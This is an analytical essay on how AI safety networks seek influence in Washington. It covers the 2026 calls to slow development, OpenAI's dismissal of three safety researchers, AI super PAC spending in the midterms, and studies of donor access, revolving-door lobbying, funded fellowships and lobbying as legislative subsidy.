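Politicians in Washington were divided. When Amodei and then Altman called for slower development in September, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told the companies to slow down if they wished but to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, wanted Congress to act urgently.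 The White House Accord at the end of the month relied on companies to police themselves. Around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This was probably the closest the government came to meeting the letter's request, but a hotline does not give anyone the means to slow development.

Anthropic went further on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. Amodei proposed a federal law with limits on how fast AI could improve itself. A day later, *Dario Amodei Again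 Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. Four months after the letter, companies had changed some of their practices, but the government had not taken up the international effort the signatories wanted.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees have much less leverage when an employer can single out a few of them. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

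OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that its investigation found the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October the company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give details of what the researchers had done.

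The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts, both summarised in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' behaviour open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers feared that the company's handling of the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

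Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what information the three shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. On either account, the researchers lost their jobs and their access to the company's systems and internal discussions. Even if OpenAI's account was accurate, colleagues who knew only that the researchers were dismissed after talking to an outside evaluator would have had reason to be more careful.

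Employees risk little by signing a public statement that their employer has endorsed. A thousand people are also harder to dismiss than three. To use labour as leverage against an employer, a group needs enough members who would act together if the employer punished one of them. "Pacing the Frontier" did not test whether its signatories would do so.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Candidates need money to reach voters, and most have some choice about where to get it. A donor's offer is worth most to a candidate with few other donors. A threat to fund an opponent can work without any spending if the candidate believes it. Super PACs can make both offers and threats, since they may spend unlimited sums on elections, but they may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

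AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by 6 November, according to figures that Gage takes from a tracker run by the publication Transformer. About $27.9 million came from groups favouring rapid development and lighter regulation, and $44.4 million from groups that wanted stricter rules or opposed the industry's political power. The main networks had these donors and general-election records:

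| Network | Main donors | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Lost the three competitive races it picked; won safe seats and Florida's 25th district |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit; Amodei and Anthropic researchers gave to its PACs | Four Democrats won; four Republicans lost and one won |
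| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they targeted lost |

The two groups in the third row defeated ten people between them. Gage scores this as 11 out of 11 because Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both groups' lists. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in an election in which Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

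Such a wave makes the effect of the money hard to isolate. If each of those nine Republicans already had a 90 per cent chance of losing and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 39 per cent of the time without AI money. A national swing pushes many races in the same direction, which makes nine losses even more likely. The groups may also have picked opponents who already looked weak.

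Public First's results suggest the same problem, because the Democrats it supported did far better than the Republicans. The simplest explanation is that party mattered more than Public First's support. The wave does not explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, but a single race cannot show that the spending decided it. A better test would compare the swing in districts where the groups spent money with that in similar districts where they did not, although the groups' choice of races would still complicate the comparison.

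Leading the Future's largest loss was in South Carolina's Senate race. Its network had spent $3.2 million supporting Darline Graham according to federal filings, or $4.8 million according to press reports. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First, the network's main rival, calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost.

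Most of the money went on the primaries, where a national swing between the parties cannot explain the results. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on them, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept that Bot Mutiny summarises in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of this, they spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Public First's side supported Bores, Leading the Future opposed him, and he lost to Micah Lasher.

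Fortune (2026) put the spending in that race at $27 million. It reported that Lasher, in his victory speech in June, told the two AI companies he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Industry opponents of regulation had helped to keep Bores out of Congress, but they had not gained a member who owed them anything. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

According to Fortune (2026), AI and cryptocurrency groups also spent millions of dollars on the Illinois primaries in March and often lost, and their advertisements rarely mentioned either technology. Even when a candidate they back wins, voters have not endorsed the groups' view of AI, because they may not know what that view is.

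Money also has less influence when rivals offer it. A candidate whom Leading the Future threatens can hope for help from Public First, and vice versa. In Florida's 25th district, the two networks backed opposing candidates. Spending can also bring bad publicity, since a candidate can campaign against the donor, as Lasher did. Unspent money may be more useful than money that has already failed to win a race. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million left and said it was committed to several election cycles, so a legislator thinking about 2028 still has to take it into account.

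The $72.3 million figure may change slightly. It comes from federal filings and updates automatically when groups amend them, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. The groups' post-election reports were due on 3 December. These should add more about donors and remaining cash than about total spending, because federal rules already require super PACs to report large late expenditures within a day or two. The figure excludes lobbying. Companies spent a record $130 million lobbying on AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026).

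### Votes and public attention

In NBC's exit poll in November 2026, 56 per cent of respondents said that AI and data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The figure is hard to interpret because the question combined two subjects, and people often agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it. A voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about human extinction could give the same answer while wanting different laws.

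The local votes on data centres were much clearer. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. Opponents are more likely to get a measure on the ballot where they are already organised, so these places may not represent the country. But voters decide a specific question themselves in a ballot measure, so a mayor who disagrees cannot satisfy them by promising to study the matter.

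A member of Congress has more ways to respond to general concern about AI than to a specific demand. Speaker Johnson could praise the companies' voluntary principles, and Senator Cruz could point to the bill he was writing. Neither had to support Senator Warner's bill, because a voter who wanted "something done" could not easily tell which of these responses was inadequate. Concern becomes a demand once voters can name the action they want and the official who is refusing it, and the official thinks refusing could lose them an election.

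Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that the push for a moratorium on data centres was becoming mainstream among House Democrats. A moratorium gives voters something more specific to ask candidates about than a general call for safety does. In South Carolina's Senate race, Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won, although the national swing makes it impossible to know how much the nickname helped. Rules for advanced models are harder to turn into a slogan, and a badly tested model is less visible to voters than a nearby data centre.

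Attention also runs out faster than money. Another crisis can displace AI from the news, and residents who have blocked a data centre in their town may lose interest in the subject. Campaigners who predict a disaster by a certain date lose credibility if it does not happen. Politicians may wait for public interest to fade, which is easier just after an election than just before one.

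## Getting a hearing: meetings, former staff and people placed in government

A network with something to offer still has to reach an official who can use it. Its members can ask for a meeting, go through someone who used to work in the official's office, or have one of their own take a job there. Placing someone in government is the most expensive of the three, because somebody has to pay a salary for a year or more, and it has been the most controversial in AI policy.

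### Asking for a meeting

In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal American campaign group with about 3.5 million members, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives to meet some of its supporters. It wanted the representatives to co-sponsor a bill to ban a chemical. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman used the campaign to test whether political donors get better access than other constituents.

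All 191 representatives belonged to the same party, and none had yet co-sponsored the bill. In each district, CREDO found about a dozen members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three whose representatives had similar voting records, ideology and seniority. In each group, they randomly picked one office to receive an email about "local campaign donors". The other two received the same email with "local constituents" instead. The members were donors in every case, so the offices differed only in whether they were told this.

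The emails went to the scheduler, who advises a member of Congress on which meetings to accept. They asked for half an hour with the member or, failing that, with the chief of staff, a legislative assistant or the local district director. CREDO sent one reminder, and Kalla and Broockman counted three weeks of silence as a refusal. Each row in this table includes the officials in the rows above it:

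| Most senior person the office offered | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Legislative assistant, district director or above | 30.7% | 37.5% | 0.17 |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

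The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the wording had made no difference. Calling the visitors donors barely improved their chance of getting a meeting, but it got them meetings with more senior people. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the numbers are small. Eight offices in the donor group offered a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, compared with three in the larger constituent group. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the gap.

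Staff could have interpreted the word "donors" in several ways. They may have hoped for a contribution, or worried that the money would go to an opponent. They may also have assumed that donors care more about an issue, know more about it or think like the party's other activists. The email did not say that anyone had given to that particular member, though some staff may have assumed so. Mentioning donors could also have made CREDO look more serious about the bill. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, so it does not show how to reduce the advantage. A cap on donations, for example, would do little if offices were looking for well-informed visitors.

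Kalla and Broockman noted in a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network that these donors were not famous. They expected wealthy donors to do even better, which seems likely, but they did not test it.

Access did not visibly change anyone's position on the bill. Nine representatives co-sponsored it during the study, in the same proportion in both groups, and several of their offices had never answered the emails. Congress never voted on the bill, and with so few co-sponsors, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

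Every visitor in the experiment was also a constituent, so it doesn't show how an office would treat an AI researcher from another state, who can't vote there. A network would do well to check whether any of its members live in the right district before it writes. The results are fairly encouraging for people without donor status, since about three in ten offices offered them a meeting with at least a legislative assistant or a district director. Such a meeting may be enough for someone who wants to fix one clause and brings something the aide can use.

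#### An experiment that found no advantage

A later experiment looked for the same advantage in American local government and did not find it. In May 2019, researchers emailed one council member in each of 1,392 municipalities in California, Texas, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania. They asked for a copy of every email the member had received in the past week. About half the messages claimed to be from a "frequent voter" and the rest from a "frequent political donor". The researchers also randomly varied whether the message cited the state's freedom of information law, gave the legal deadline and mentioned a lawyer.

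Self-described donors received replies 1.2 percentage points less often than voters, a difference well within the range of chance. Allowing for sampling error, the true effect could be anything from a disadvantage of about six points to an advantage of about four. Citing the law had a clearer effect, raising the reply rate by about nine points and the share of councils that handed over the emails by about five.

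The two experiments can both be right, because they tested different requests. A scheduler can give a member's time to almost anyone, but the law requires most councils to release records to anyone who asks. Officials may also be wary of a request for a week of private correspondence, even from a donor. The councils heard from a lone stranger whose claim to be a donor they could not easily check, whereas CREDO was a real organisation offering a dozen real people.

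The two experiments also measured different outcomes. The council experiment recorded whether anyone replied and whether the records arrived, but not how senior the people who replied were. In the Congress experiment, donors clearly met more senior people, but the five-point gap in getting any meeting could have been due to chance. The results do not differ much on the outcome that both experiments measured in roughly the same way.

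Even within Congress, the evidence is mixed. In an earlier experiment with congressional staff, Michelle Chin and colleagues found no preference for meeting requests from political action committees over those from constituents. The evidence that donors have an advantage in getting meetings therefore comes mainly from one well-designed experiment, which involved one party and one liberal group.

People who don't donate can also offer something legislators want. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* says that legislators need both electoral support and policy-relevant information to succeed. A network of researchers can offer the information, but a scheduler can't easily tell good information from bad in a stranger's email, so it helps if someone the office already trusts will vouch for the sender.

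### Going through former staff

A former aide may know who in the office handles a subject and how the boss makes decisions. People still in the office are also more likely to return the aide's calls. Lobbying firms hire many such people. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2012) reports that lobbyists with some federal government experience generated 56 per cent of the firms' revenue between 1998 and 2008. Clients may be paying for these lobbyists' contacts, but people who get jobs in Congress may also be unusually able, or may have learned things there that would be valuable even without contacts.

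To tell these explanations apart, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues looked at lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress and asked what happened to their revenue when that member left. The lobbyist was as clever as before and knew just as much about procedure, but no longer had a former boss in office. The central equation, slightly simplified, was:

log revenue of lobbyist *i* in period *t* = *αᵢ* + *β* × (serving politicians *i* used to work for) + experience + period effects + error

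The term *αᵢ* captures everything about a lobbyist that stays the same, such as ability. The period effects are separate for each party and chamber, so a bad year for all Republican lobbyists is not attributed to the loss of one contact. The coefficient *β* then measures how much a former boss in office adds to a lobbyist's revenue.

When a senator left the Senate, the lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue on average. For the median former aide, this came to about $182,000 a year. That figure counts the full value of contracts the lobbyist shared with colleagues, so the lobbyist's own pay would have fallen by less. Revenue had not been declining beforehand. It dropped in the first six months after the senator left and was still about 20 per cent down three years later. The estimated loss for those who had worked for a House member was smaller and could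 have been zero.

The losses were larger when the departing politician had more power. They reached 36 per cent for lobbyists connected to a member of the Senate Finance Committee, 31 per cent for Senate Appropriations and 35 per cent for the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law. Lobbyists whose former boss sat on neither of the main tax and spending committees in their chamber had no detectable loss. A network deciding whom to hire might therefore ask which committee the person's former boss sits on and how long the boss is likely to stay in office.

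These figures give the market price of a connection but do not show that the connection changed any law. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of a return for clients. Companies presumably expect one, but they could be overpaying or buying early warning of a decision they cannot change. The price also covers more than access. A former aide knows how a particular senator thinks, and that knowledge loses most of its value when the senator retires.

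#### Contacts compared with expertise

A network of AI researchers has more expertise than contacts, so it matters whether lobbyists' clients pay for expertise or for contacts. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) examines records of about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. It counts lobbyists as experts if their work covered a narrow range of issues. It uses a lobbyist's own campaign contributions to a politician as a sign that the two were connected, since there is no complete record of private conversations.

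Lobbyists tended to follow the politicians they had connections to from one subject to another. If a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, a connected lobbyist became more likely to work on defence in the next Congress. A lobbyist who sold only knowledge of health policy would have had little reason to switch.

Politicians were mostly connected to lobbyists from their own party, but experts were more likely than other lobbyists to be connected to a politician of the opposite party. This fits the idea that politicians will listen to people they disagree with when they want to learn something. Lobbyists associated with a party earned more when it held power, but the experts' connections across parties suggest that a group known for its expertise would lose less from a change of majority.

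Lobbyists with political connections and those with subject expertise both earned more than others, but the premium for connections was more consistent. When Congress took up an issue, specialists in it did not earn noticeably more, and non-specialists entered the market instead. The most likely explanation is that contacts are scarcer than expertise. Expertise may earn lobbyists more in AI policy, where government has few specialists of its own, than it did in these data, which end in 2008.

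#### Rules on leaving Congress

American law limits whom some former congressional staff can approach in the year after they leave. The Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007 strengthened an existing one-year ban for staff who earn at least 75 per cent of a member's salary. Members have been paid $174,000 since 2009, which puts the threshold at $130,500. A former House aide who earned that much may not approach the members, committees and offices they worked for, and a former Senate aide may not approach any Senate office. The ban applies whether or not the person registers as a lobbyist, so a nonprofit that hires a senior Senate aide cannot have that person contact the Senate until the year is over.

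Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* (the title uses the shorthand for Washington's lobbying industry) found that some staff avoided the ban by holding down their own pay. Using salary records for more than 59,000 full-time staff from 2001 to 2016, Wirsching compared how many earned just under the threshold with how many earned just over it. There was no unusual gap before the Act, but afterwards about 18 per cent more earned just under it. The bunching was strongest among committee and Senate staff, whose contacts are especially valuable. A senior staffer told Wirsching about a colleague who had asked not to get a pay rise because it would have triggered the ban.

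Staff whose pay fell from above the threshold to below it were two to three percentage points more likely to become lobbyists that year or the next. The usual rate was about 1.5 per cent a year. Those who moved to lobbying firms had estimated first-year revenue of about $215,000, compared with $98,000 for former colleagues under the ban. The advantage fell sharply once the ban expired and both groups could call Congress freely, which supports the view that clients were paying for contact.

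Staff chose whether to accept lower pay, so the ones who did may already have been more determined to become lobbyists. There were only 796 of them after the Act, and the later fall in their advantage was statistically clear in only some comparisons. Wirsching accepts that the law may have slowed movement from Congress into lobbying overall. But a rule based on salary is easy to avoid when staff can influence their salaries, and lengthening the ban would not fix that.

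### Putting people in government

Besides hiring former government staff, a network can have its own members join the government. Some take posts with real authority. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House AI task force, was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders are among the main donors to Leading the Future. But most of the dispute over these placements in AI policy has concerned fellows, who have much less power. A fellow typically joins an office as a temporary adviser and is paid by an outside organisation. A secondment is similar, except that the adviser is on loan from their existing employer.

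The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, runs the best-known fellowship of this kind for AI. Its call for applicants in summer 2026, which Rutgers posted for its students, offered one or two years of funding for full-time work in Congress, the executive branch or a think tank. Past fellows have worked at the Department of War and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon has placed historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers and data scientists.

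A placement involves several decisions by different people:

- Horizon chooses the fellows and gives them about ten weeks of part-time training.
- Horizon then helps each fellow find a host, but an office has to be willing to take them.
- Horizon pays the fellow. The 2026 terms on Opportunity Desk, a listings site, gave base salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows.
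- The host supervises the fellow and directs all their work.

Offices have good reason to accept, because members of Congress pay their staff from a fixed allowance. The average full-time staffer in Wirsching's data earned $63,576 a year. Prices have risen since those data were collected, but many offices would still struggle to hire an AI specialist at the salary Horizon pays. The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff describe much of lobbying as a "legislative subsidy", in which groups help legislators who already agree with them to do more. A free staff member is a very direct subsidy of this kind. If Hall and Deardorff are right, the offices that want an AI fellow may be the ones that already planned to work on AI.

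Horizon has since started a faster program for the executive branch. In July 2026 it advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for technical and policy specialists who could start work on AI security as soon as possible. In the announcement, also on Opportunity Desk, Horizon said a shortage of government staff with the right expertise was holding up the federal response to recent models.

TechCongress, another nonprofit, also places technologists as fellows, but only in congressional offices. A criminal conflict-of-interest law bars executive branch staff, including most people on loan from outside, from working on particular matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. The law does not cover congressional staff, who follow House or Senate ethics rules.

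Financial conflict rules work best for people who stand to make money, such as an engineer on leave from an AI company who advises on a contract the company wants. They are less useful against the main complaint of Horizon's critics, who were concerned about its donors' beliefs and ties to AI companies. Horizon itself does not sell AI and would not profit from a law that restricts it, and a fellow would not necessarily have to declare the donors' beliefs or ties as a financial interest.

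#### GovAI's expansion in Washington

GovAI, a research organisation that began at Yale in 2016, runs fellowships in which people do research rather than work in government. On 13 November 2026, GovAI (2026) announced that it had opened a permanent office in Washington and hoped to increase its US policy research team from five people to dozens. It had brought in 13 fellows in autumn 2025 and another 17 in summer 2026, each for three months. Fellows work under expert supervision and meet people in the field, according to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026).

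GovAI also runs a part-time programme for people who already work in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. Three groups had finished by November 2026, and a fourth was due to finish in December. Because participants keep their jobs, GovAI doesn't have to persuade offices to take them or pay their salaries, and the programme avoids the most obvious objection to Horizon. GovAI gains ties to officials, who get training and colleagues they can call. A sceptic could still ask who designs the course and which views it leaves out.

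GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* mentions alumni, affiliates and staff with experience in the National Security Council, the White House science office and the Senate. GovAI may have helped people into government, recruited people who had already worked there, or both.

### The dispute over philanthropy-funded fellows

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), which reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in important congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy was a grant-making organisation financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bordelon wrote that the wider network was pushing the danger of an AI catastrophe to the top of the agenda, which might crowd out other concerns and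 benefit leading AI companies with links to the network.

Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Politico had shown Open Philanthropy "covertly wielding influence across Washington". A week after Politico's report, Matsakis (2023) found in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded AI policy groups had appeared in Washington within months. Most had links to effective altruism, and some wanted limits on the development of advanced models. A legislator could therefore have heard similar advice from a fellow in the office and from an outside think tank without realising that the same funder supported both.

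Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, made the more specific charge that a licensing system for AI would protect a few large firms that could afford to comply, including those in Open Philanthropy's network. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI and Horizon's initial funder. Raji's argument is reasonable, since small companies often find fixed compliance costs harder to bear. But it does not show that the fellows wanted licensing to protect large firms, or that they promoted it at all.

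Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied in comments to Politico that Horizon was separate from the foundation. He said Horizon's founders were consultants to Open Philanthropy when they started the fellowship, but only until they could set up their own organisation and pay fellows directly. He rejected the suggestion that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. The New American, a conservative magazine, repeated his comments.

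This answers the charge that a donor was giving fellows orders, especially as the host office directs their work, but it does less to answer concerns about dependence. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* put Horizon's initial funding from Open Philanthropy at $2.9 million and reported another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, which Moskovitz and Tuna also run. An organisation that relies on one couple for that much money has reason to keep them happy, even if they never ask about individual fellows.

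A programme's choice of fellows probably matters more than any instructions it gives them later. If a programme mostly selected people who already feared an AI catastrophe, each could give sincere advice and the overall effect would still favour that view. Critics would need to show that the fellows' opinions differed from those of other qualified applicants. Horizon could help settle the question by publishing anonymised information about the applicants it turns down.

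"Covertly" is a strong word for a programme that advertises openly and publishes its fellows' names and placements. But a visitor to a Senate office can still meet a fellow without knowing who pays them. Naming the funder on the fellow's business card or email signature would be easy and would let visitors judge the advice for themselves.

"Took over" also looks exaggerated in hindsight. By December 2026, more than three years after the article, Congress had not created the licensing system that Raji feared. The White House had asked Congress not to set up a new AI regulator, and the main federal agreement with AI companies was voluntary. The fellows may still have affected the wording of particular bills or the questions at a hearing. Researchers could test this by comparing offices that received a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but did not get one.

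### Where the fellows went

A fellowship could also influence policy later, if fellows stay in government after their outside funding ends. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, reported that every fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service. The fellows Founders Pledge interviewed said Horizon had affected their decision to enter public service.

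A rate of 100 per cent does not show how many fellows would have ended up in policy anyway. Someone who applies for a year in Washington probably already wants that kind of career. Even Founders Pledge, which was urging donors to give Horizon more money, said it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

"Policy or public service" is also a broad category. It could include a civil servant who advises ministers or legislators of any party, an analyst at a think tank with the same funder as Horizon, and perhaps a company's head of government affairs. Someone worried about outside influence would view these jobs very differently. A count of former fellows by employer, with the source of each salary, would be far more informative than the overall percentage.

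## Supplying evidence, advice and draft text

A fellow can serve as a full-time AI specialist in a legislator's office for a year, but most of the help that networks give is much smaller, such as a two-page memo, an answer over the phone or new wording for one clause. Offices accept this help because they are short of time. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) writes that members of Congress had at least seven AI bills or drafts to consider by November 2026, from incident reporting to a ban on superintelligence. The aides who follow these bills often also handle other subjects and constituents. According to ethanelasky, who works in AI safety, many of them want to know more about AI but do not know whom to trust.

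### Lobbying as a subsidy

Political scientists have usually explained lobbying as either trading something, such as campaign money, for a vote or persuading legislators by telling them something new. Neither explains why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbyists subsidise the work of legislators who already agree with them, rather than changing their minds. A legislator who wants to change a policy has to draft amendments, negotiate and win over colleagues, and no office has enough staff to do this on every issue its member cares about. Lobbyists specialise, so they can supply research, a speech or a count of likely votes with little extra effort.

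The form of the help affects how much of it reaches the lobbyist's issue. Suppose an office spends 20 of its 100 hours on AI. A network gives it finished work that would have taken staff 20 hours, such as a speech on AI that the member had already planned to give. The staff can now use those 20 hours for anything. If they divide them in the same proportions as before, AI gains only 4 hours. If the office had already been spending 60 of its 100 hours on AI, AI would gain 12.

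Now suppose the network matches each hour the office spends on AI with an hour of help, as when a specialist and an aide work through an amendment together. If the first office still spends 20 of its own hours, AI gets 40 hours in total, although the network has given no more time than before.

| Help given to the invented office | Hours on AI | Hours on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 |
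| 20 hours of finished work | 24 | 96 |
| One hour for each hour the office spends on AI | 40 | 80 |

Hall and Deardorff thought most lobbying resembled the last row, because only the legislator can introduce an amendment or call in a favour from a colleague. The offer may also lead an aide to put other work aside, which would give AI even more time and other subjects less.

On this theory, lobbyists would concentrate on their strongest allies, especially productive ones such as committee chairs, and mostly leave opponents and undecided legislators alone. The theory also explains why offices call think tanks that have no money or votes to offer. Earlier studies had already found these patterns, and Hall and Deardorff designed the theory to account for them, so the fit is only modest support for it. A harder test would be to help randomly chosen offices and see whether the allies among them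 then did more work on the issue.

The theory still allows for persuasion when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming, and the result is in doubt. These conditions seldom occur together, because much of the work on a bill happens in committee or in private, where there may be no close vote to win.

A subsidy of this kind can distort representation even if every legislator is honest. If an AI company can lend specialists to ten friendly offices and a parents' group has only one volunteer, the legislators will spend more of their time on the company's concerns, even though none of them has taken a bribe or changed position.

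### Whether information changes positions

Besides helping legislators who already agree with them, many networks hope to persuade others, expecting them to change their minds when they hear the facts. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested this in four experiments in two American state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, working with three real lobbyists on bills then under consideration.

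The first experiment took place in a Southern state and concerned 16 bills to benefit veterans. A disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues met legislators in their offices and briefed each one on four randomly chosen bills. A nonpartisan staff member from the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave the same information to other legislators. The researchers then recorded which legislators co-sponsored each bill.

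In the other three experiments, legislators in a Northern state received information about funding for colleges and students, first from a private college's lobbyist and later from the president of a trade association. The researchers measured support by counting tweets in favor, because legislators there do not co-sponsor individual budget lines.

| Who gave the information, and how | Support without it | Support with it | Adjusted difference, in points (standard error) |
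|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, in person, 2016 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| Legislative staffer, in person, 2016 | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (3.1) |
| College lobbyist, by email, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| College lobbyist, by email and post, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| Trade association president, by email, 2018 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. A true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so the veterans' advocate probably changed support by somewhere between a five-point drop and a three-point rise.

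The mix of bills inflated the staffer's apparent effect. By chance, the staffer had briefed legislators unusually often on two bills that were popular anyway. When Camp and colleagues compared support for each bill with and without a briefing, the gap fell from more than ten points to four. The true effect could be anywhere from a loss of two points to a gain of ten, so this experiment alone does not establish that the staffer persuaded anyone. It also does not firmly establish that the staffer did better than the advocate. Camp and colleagues are more confident, partly because Zelizer had run an experiment with the same staffer a year earlier and found a gain of about five points. Given that earlier result, a real effect seems more likely than not.

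The experiments tested a fairly weak kind of lobbying. In two of the Northern experiments, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet and varied only whether they also received a one-page research summary. In all four, the text of the bills was largely settled. The experiments did not measure the effect of a specialist helping a committee lawyer write a clause months earlier, which is the kind of help Hall and Deardorff thought mattered most.

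#### Lobbying over a meal

*Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) varied the setting rather than the messenger. A lobbying firm randomly divided California's state legislators into three groups. It asked one group to meet in their offices and another to meet in a local restaurant, and requested no meeting with the third. In both settings, the lobbyist asked legislators to support a state policy and say so on social media.

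Legislators in the restaurant group publicly backed the policy more often than those in the other two groups, and an office visit did no better than no contact. In Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers put the advantage at more than 25 percentage points, but Camp and colleagues cite 12 points for the same experiment. The larger figure may count only legislators who met the lobbyist, since some of those invited did not. Either figure is a large effect for a single meal. One of the researchers, Pamela Lopez, is a partner in a lobbying firm and has a professional interest in the result, although the random assignment limits how far that could have affected it.

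A restaurant gives the visitor uninterrupted time, and people in a good mood may agree more readily. Legislators may also feel they owe a small favour to someone who has taken them out. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and a social media post is an easy favour to grant. The meals were least effective with legislators whose politics were far from the group's, so some of the effect may have come from sympathetic legislators saying in public what they already believed.

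In the studies of office visits and lobbyists' briefings, good information from someone with an interest in the bill did not visibly move legislators. Legislators have more reason to believe a caucus staffer, who has no outside client and must work with them for the rest of the session. Constituents may have a different advantage. In an experiment by Alan Yan that Camp and colleagues describe, a call from an interest group's staff did not win legislators' support, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

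A network of AI researchers could apply these findings by taking its evidence to the legislature's research staff, who can check it and pass on what holds up. This would probably be more effective than emailing every member, and officials could reasonably find it more acceptable than an undisclosed dinner.

### Three ways to run a meeting

The CeSIA co-founder who preferred briefing the French executive to briefing parliament has described three ways to run a meeting. The first, the "bazooka" in the co-founder's term, is to deliver every prepared point regardless of what the official is working on. Technically trained newcomers who think there is little time left tend to do this. It is less risky in a large parliament than in a small, closely connected executive.

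The visitor can also be useful by asking what the official has to deal with this month, then sending a short note on it or introducing somebody who can help, even if the subject has little to do with the visitor's own concerns. A note might point out that the official can safely support a measure because another government document already uses the same wording.

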